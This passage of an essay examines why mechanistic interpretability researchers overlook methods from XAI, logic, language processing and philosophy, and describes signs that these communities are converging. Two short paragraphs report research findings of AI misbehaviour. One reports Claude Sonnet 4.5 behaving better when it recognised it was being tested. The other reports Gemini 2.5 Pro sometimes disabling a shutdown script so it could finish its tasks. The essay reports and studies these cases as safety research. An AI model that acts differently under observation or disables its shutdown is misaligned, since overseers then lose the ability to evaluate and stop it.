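Training programmes may also help explain why outside work is missed. MATS, which began in 2021, has become a main way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Participants typically write a paper in a few months, with weekly advice from a mentor. This leaves little time to read beyond the mentor's interests, so each new group could easily inherit the mentor's blind spots. Testing this would require comparing participants' reference lists with those of doctoral students working on the same topics. Training programmes also cannot explain the sparse citations in Olah's 2020 article or Anthropic's 2022 paper on softmax linear units, since trainees wrote neither.

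Funding may also help explain why outside work is missed. Charities linked to the effective altruism movement have given millions of dollars to MI research. But Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that this funding encouraged language-processing researchers to adopt the MI label, which would bring the groups closer. Safety funding also doesn't prevent wide reading, since the compact-proofs team had it and still engaged with the verification literature.

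A few laboratories also strongly influence what people work on. After Anthropic published promising results with SAEs in 2023, about ten follow-ups appeared within roughly a year. Language-processing researchers had already been publishing on sparse representations since at least 2018. Older work on an idea is easy to miss when everyone is reading the same new paper about it. This doesn't explain, however, why the community overlooked some old ideas and not others.

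One safety researcher reports often hearing people in the community advise juniors to start a project rather than read much. This is one person's account, but some published advice is similar. A guide for newcomers, updated in September 2025, recommends spending at most a month on the basics and calls months of reading a common mistake among academics. It also recommends checking for earlier work before starting a serious project, which AI tools have made much easier, so its advice is mainly about when to read. But newcomers have to know what to look for. The guide lists activation patching, linear probes, SAEs and examining the texts that most activate a feature as essential techniques, and someone who knows only these is unlikely to use an AI tool to search for work on Harsanyi dividends.

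Different vocabularies make such searches harder. For example, activation patching is also called interchange intervention. Even a shared word can mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) shows that MI researchers use "feature" both for a direction inside a model and for what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the medical database PubMed for MI papers, they mostly found research on mechanisms in medicine, including a study of brain tumours. Vocabulary can explain accidental oversights, but not cases like Olah's 2020 article, which mentioned the disentanglement literature by name without discussing it further.

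There is less evidence that geography matters. Sharkey and colleagues' review comes mostly from researchers at American or British organisations, and the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has no authors at institutions in mainland China or Latin America. But the survey does have authors at Tel Aviv University, the Technion and Bar-Ilan University, and the MI community absorbed RASP, which came from Israel. European research on concepts also reached the community, partly through Thomas Fel's work with Martin Wattenberg on SAEs. The Shanghai group publishes at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, as MI researchers do, so venue cannot explain why the review omits its work on interactions. Venue better explains why logic-based work is missed, since much of it appears at AAAI, IJCAI and KR. Researchers who run experiments might overlook complexity theorems like the Chilean groups' regardless of where the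 theorems came from.

Personal contact fits the pattern better than any of these causes, since Belinkov, Wattenberg and Geiger each carried ideas between the communities. SHAP and integrated gradients are famous enough to be cited without such contact. The automata researchers of the 1990s and today's logicians have had neither the contact nor the fame. This inference rests on a handful of cases, and shared interests may have led to both the contact and the citations.

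### Reasons for setting methods aside

Researchers who want to find deception in large language models have good reason to be selective about outside methods, because most were first shown to work on image classifiers, tables of data or very small networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it holds research on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because their quirks may not carry over to the most capable systems. The team applies this standard to GPT-2 Small, which many MI researchers have studied, so it isn't simply a way to exclude outsiders. But the MI community adopted this caution late. In 2022 and 2023 it was enthusiastic about circuits in models no larger than those used in some of the outside work it ignored.

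Logic-based explanation requires so much computation that solvers struggle even with image classifiers of a few layers. This is a strong objection to the approach, but it is less clear that it explains why the work was neglected. The team behind compact proofs gave written reasons for not using existing verification methods. When a paper simply doesn't cite abductive explanations, however, we can't tell whether the researchers rejected them as too slow or had never heard of them.

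The DeepMind team says it doubts models that are designed to be interpretable because, despite some progress, it sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most advanced models. Barez and colleagues also object that concept bottlenecks usually require designers to list the concepts in advance. If the main worry is a failure that nobody has thought of, a method that can discover new features may be more useful.

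Much of XAI also had a different purpose. A bank explaining a refused loan can usually assume that its model behaves the same whether or not it is being watched, but alignment researchers can't assume this about the models they study. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Subtracting a steering vector for this awareness from its activations raised the rate to about 8%. A map of influential words might have shown what made the tests look artificial, but it couldn't have shown how the model would behave if it were less aware of being tested.

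The same case shows why a method's original purpose is a poor guide to its usefulness. The vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them. TCAV, which Kim and colleagues developed to explain image classifiers, also finds its vectors by contrasting examples of a concept.

By 2020, several saliency methods had failed tests on randomised networks, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list other critical papers going back to 2016. Olah was right to want something better. These problems were a reason to distrust particular vision methods, but they did not justify ignoring probing or concept research. The community later accepted this in practice when it began using gradient-based attribution to find circuits.

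Reviewers turn such judgements into rules about what to include. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) excludes "purely surface-level explanations" and "black-box perturbations", along with classical machine-learning models and older work its authors consider irrelevant to MI. It covers only work from 2018 onward, so a newcomer who relied on it would probably never learn about the automata of the 1990s. Barez and colleagues explain their reasons in more detail. They cover a method in depth if it examines a network's internals and supports causal claims, and they treat input attribution briefly because it identifies which inputs matter without showing how the network uses them.

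They make an exception for training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to examples it learned from. They acknowledge that it meets neither condition, but give it a full section because researchers increasingly combine it with MI. One could make a similar case for methods that find interactions between inputs, since Butler and colleagues had already combined one of them, ProxySPEX, with MI by applying it to attention heads.

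The DeepMind team has been just as willing to set aside its own methods. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and predicted that classifiers built on their features would work better on unfamiliar data. This was mostly false, and SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team made SAEs a lower priority but still recommended them for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

### When reinvention is worth the cost

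Some members of the community reject the idea that researchers should master a literature before adding to it, because reading takes time away from thinking and the best balance differs between people and problems. Suppose a thorough search takes 40 hours and has a 10% chance of finding a result that saves 200 hours. The average saving is 20 hours, so the search is not worth doing. It is clearly worth doing if an AI system can do it with one hour of the researcher's time.

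Reinvention may also produce better ideas. On one view, people have original ideas when they know an unusual combination of facts, so a field where everyone has read the same papers will miss some original ideas. One supporter of this view recalls Geoffrey Hinton advising new graduate students to work on a problem for months before reading about it. A second derivation can also be clearer than the first, or reveal a use that the original researchers hadn't considered.

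These arguments for ignoring the literature are stronger when starting a project than when publishing one. A researcher who ignores the literature for three months and then reads it before publishing gets most of the benefit, and can still tell readers what was already known. The calculation above also counts only lost time, but someone who doesn't know that probes can succeed on random networks may publish a false conclusion, and others may spend months building on it. Academic reviewers are supposed to catch such mistakes, though they don't always, and forum authors have to find their own critics.

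### Neglect in the other direction

Outside researchers overlooked MI as well. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many language-processing researchers did not know a second interpretability community was growing on forums and chat servers. MI researchers may have taken their absence there as a lack of interest.

XAI is so much larger than MI that most of its researchers could easily have missed MI. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 1,963 publications for 2024 in Web of Science under "explainable artificial intelligence", about 85 times as many as for MI. The database's gaps exaggerate the difference, but they would also have hidden MI from anyone who relied on databases to follow the subject. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka suggest that the expertise and effort needed to take a model apart also limit interest in MI.

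Philosophers have had a similar problem. Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at a centre for the philosophy of AI in Copenhagen, want MI researchers to read more philosophy. But they admit that many philosophers lack the technical knowledge to contribute, and they ask philosophers to read MI papers closely and publish where MI researchers will see their work.

### Signs of convergence

The communities now meet more often. In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the field's next five years. Potts (2025) published a draft of his contribution, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, in advance to start a wider discussion. Language-processing researchers such as Mor Geva, Yanai Elazar and Hassan Sajjad wrote Barez and colleagues' survey with people from safety organisations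 and an Anthropic researcher. The survey describes separate communities as increasingly converging under the name mechanistic interpretability.

Google DeepMind's shift to practical goals should make its interpretability team more open to outside methods. Nanda, who leads the team, described the change in a talk on 1 December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now starts with a safety problem and tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they count as mechanistic interpretability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda also said he had become "a big convert to probes", which language-processing researchers had used for years.

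The team did not need a model's internals for one of its investigations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

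This approach removes a reason for rejecting outside methods, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will hear of them. The team recommends first trying simple methods that the community already knows, namely prompting, steering, probing, reading a model's reasoning and writing the start of its answer for it. Someone would still have to suggest a method from logic or game theory and show that it beats the familiar ones on a safety problem.

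Other researchers have asked for help from particular fields. Méloux and colleagues want circuit researchers to adopt standard statistical practices, such as resampling their data. Williams and colleagues argue for drawing on philosophy, and their best evidence is a series of experiments on whether language models can introspect. Early studies measured only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model might infer the right answer from what it had read about similar systems. He then worked with mechanistic interpretability researchers on a stricter test of whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs.

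Anthropic's research on introspection drew on this work. Lederman and Mahowald then argued that Anthropic's results showed that a model could notice an artificial change to its internal state, but not that it could directly access what the change represented. Philosophers have similarly influenced research on lie detection. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes for truth failed to generalise, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with new datasets and with experiments that changed the model's activations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that such exchanges are still exceptions, and recommend joint supervision of students, philosophers in residence at mechanistic interpretability laboratories and grants that require mixed teams.
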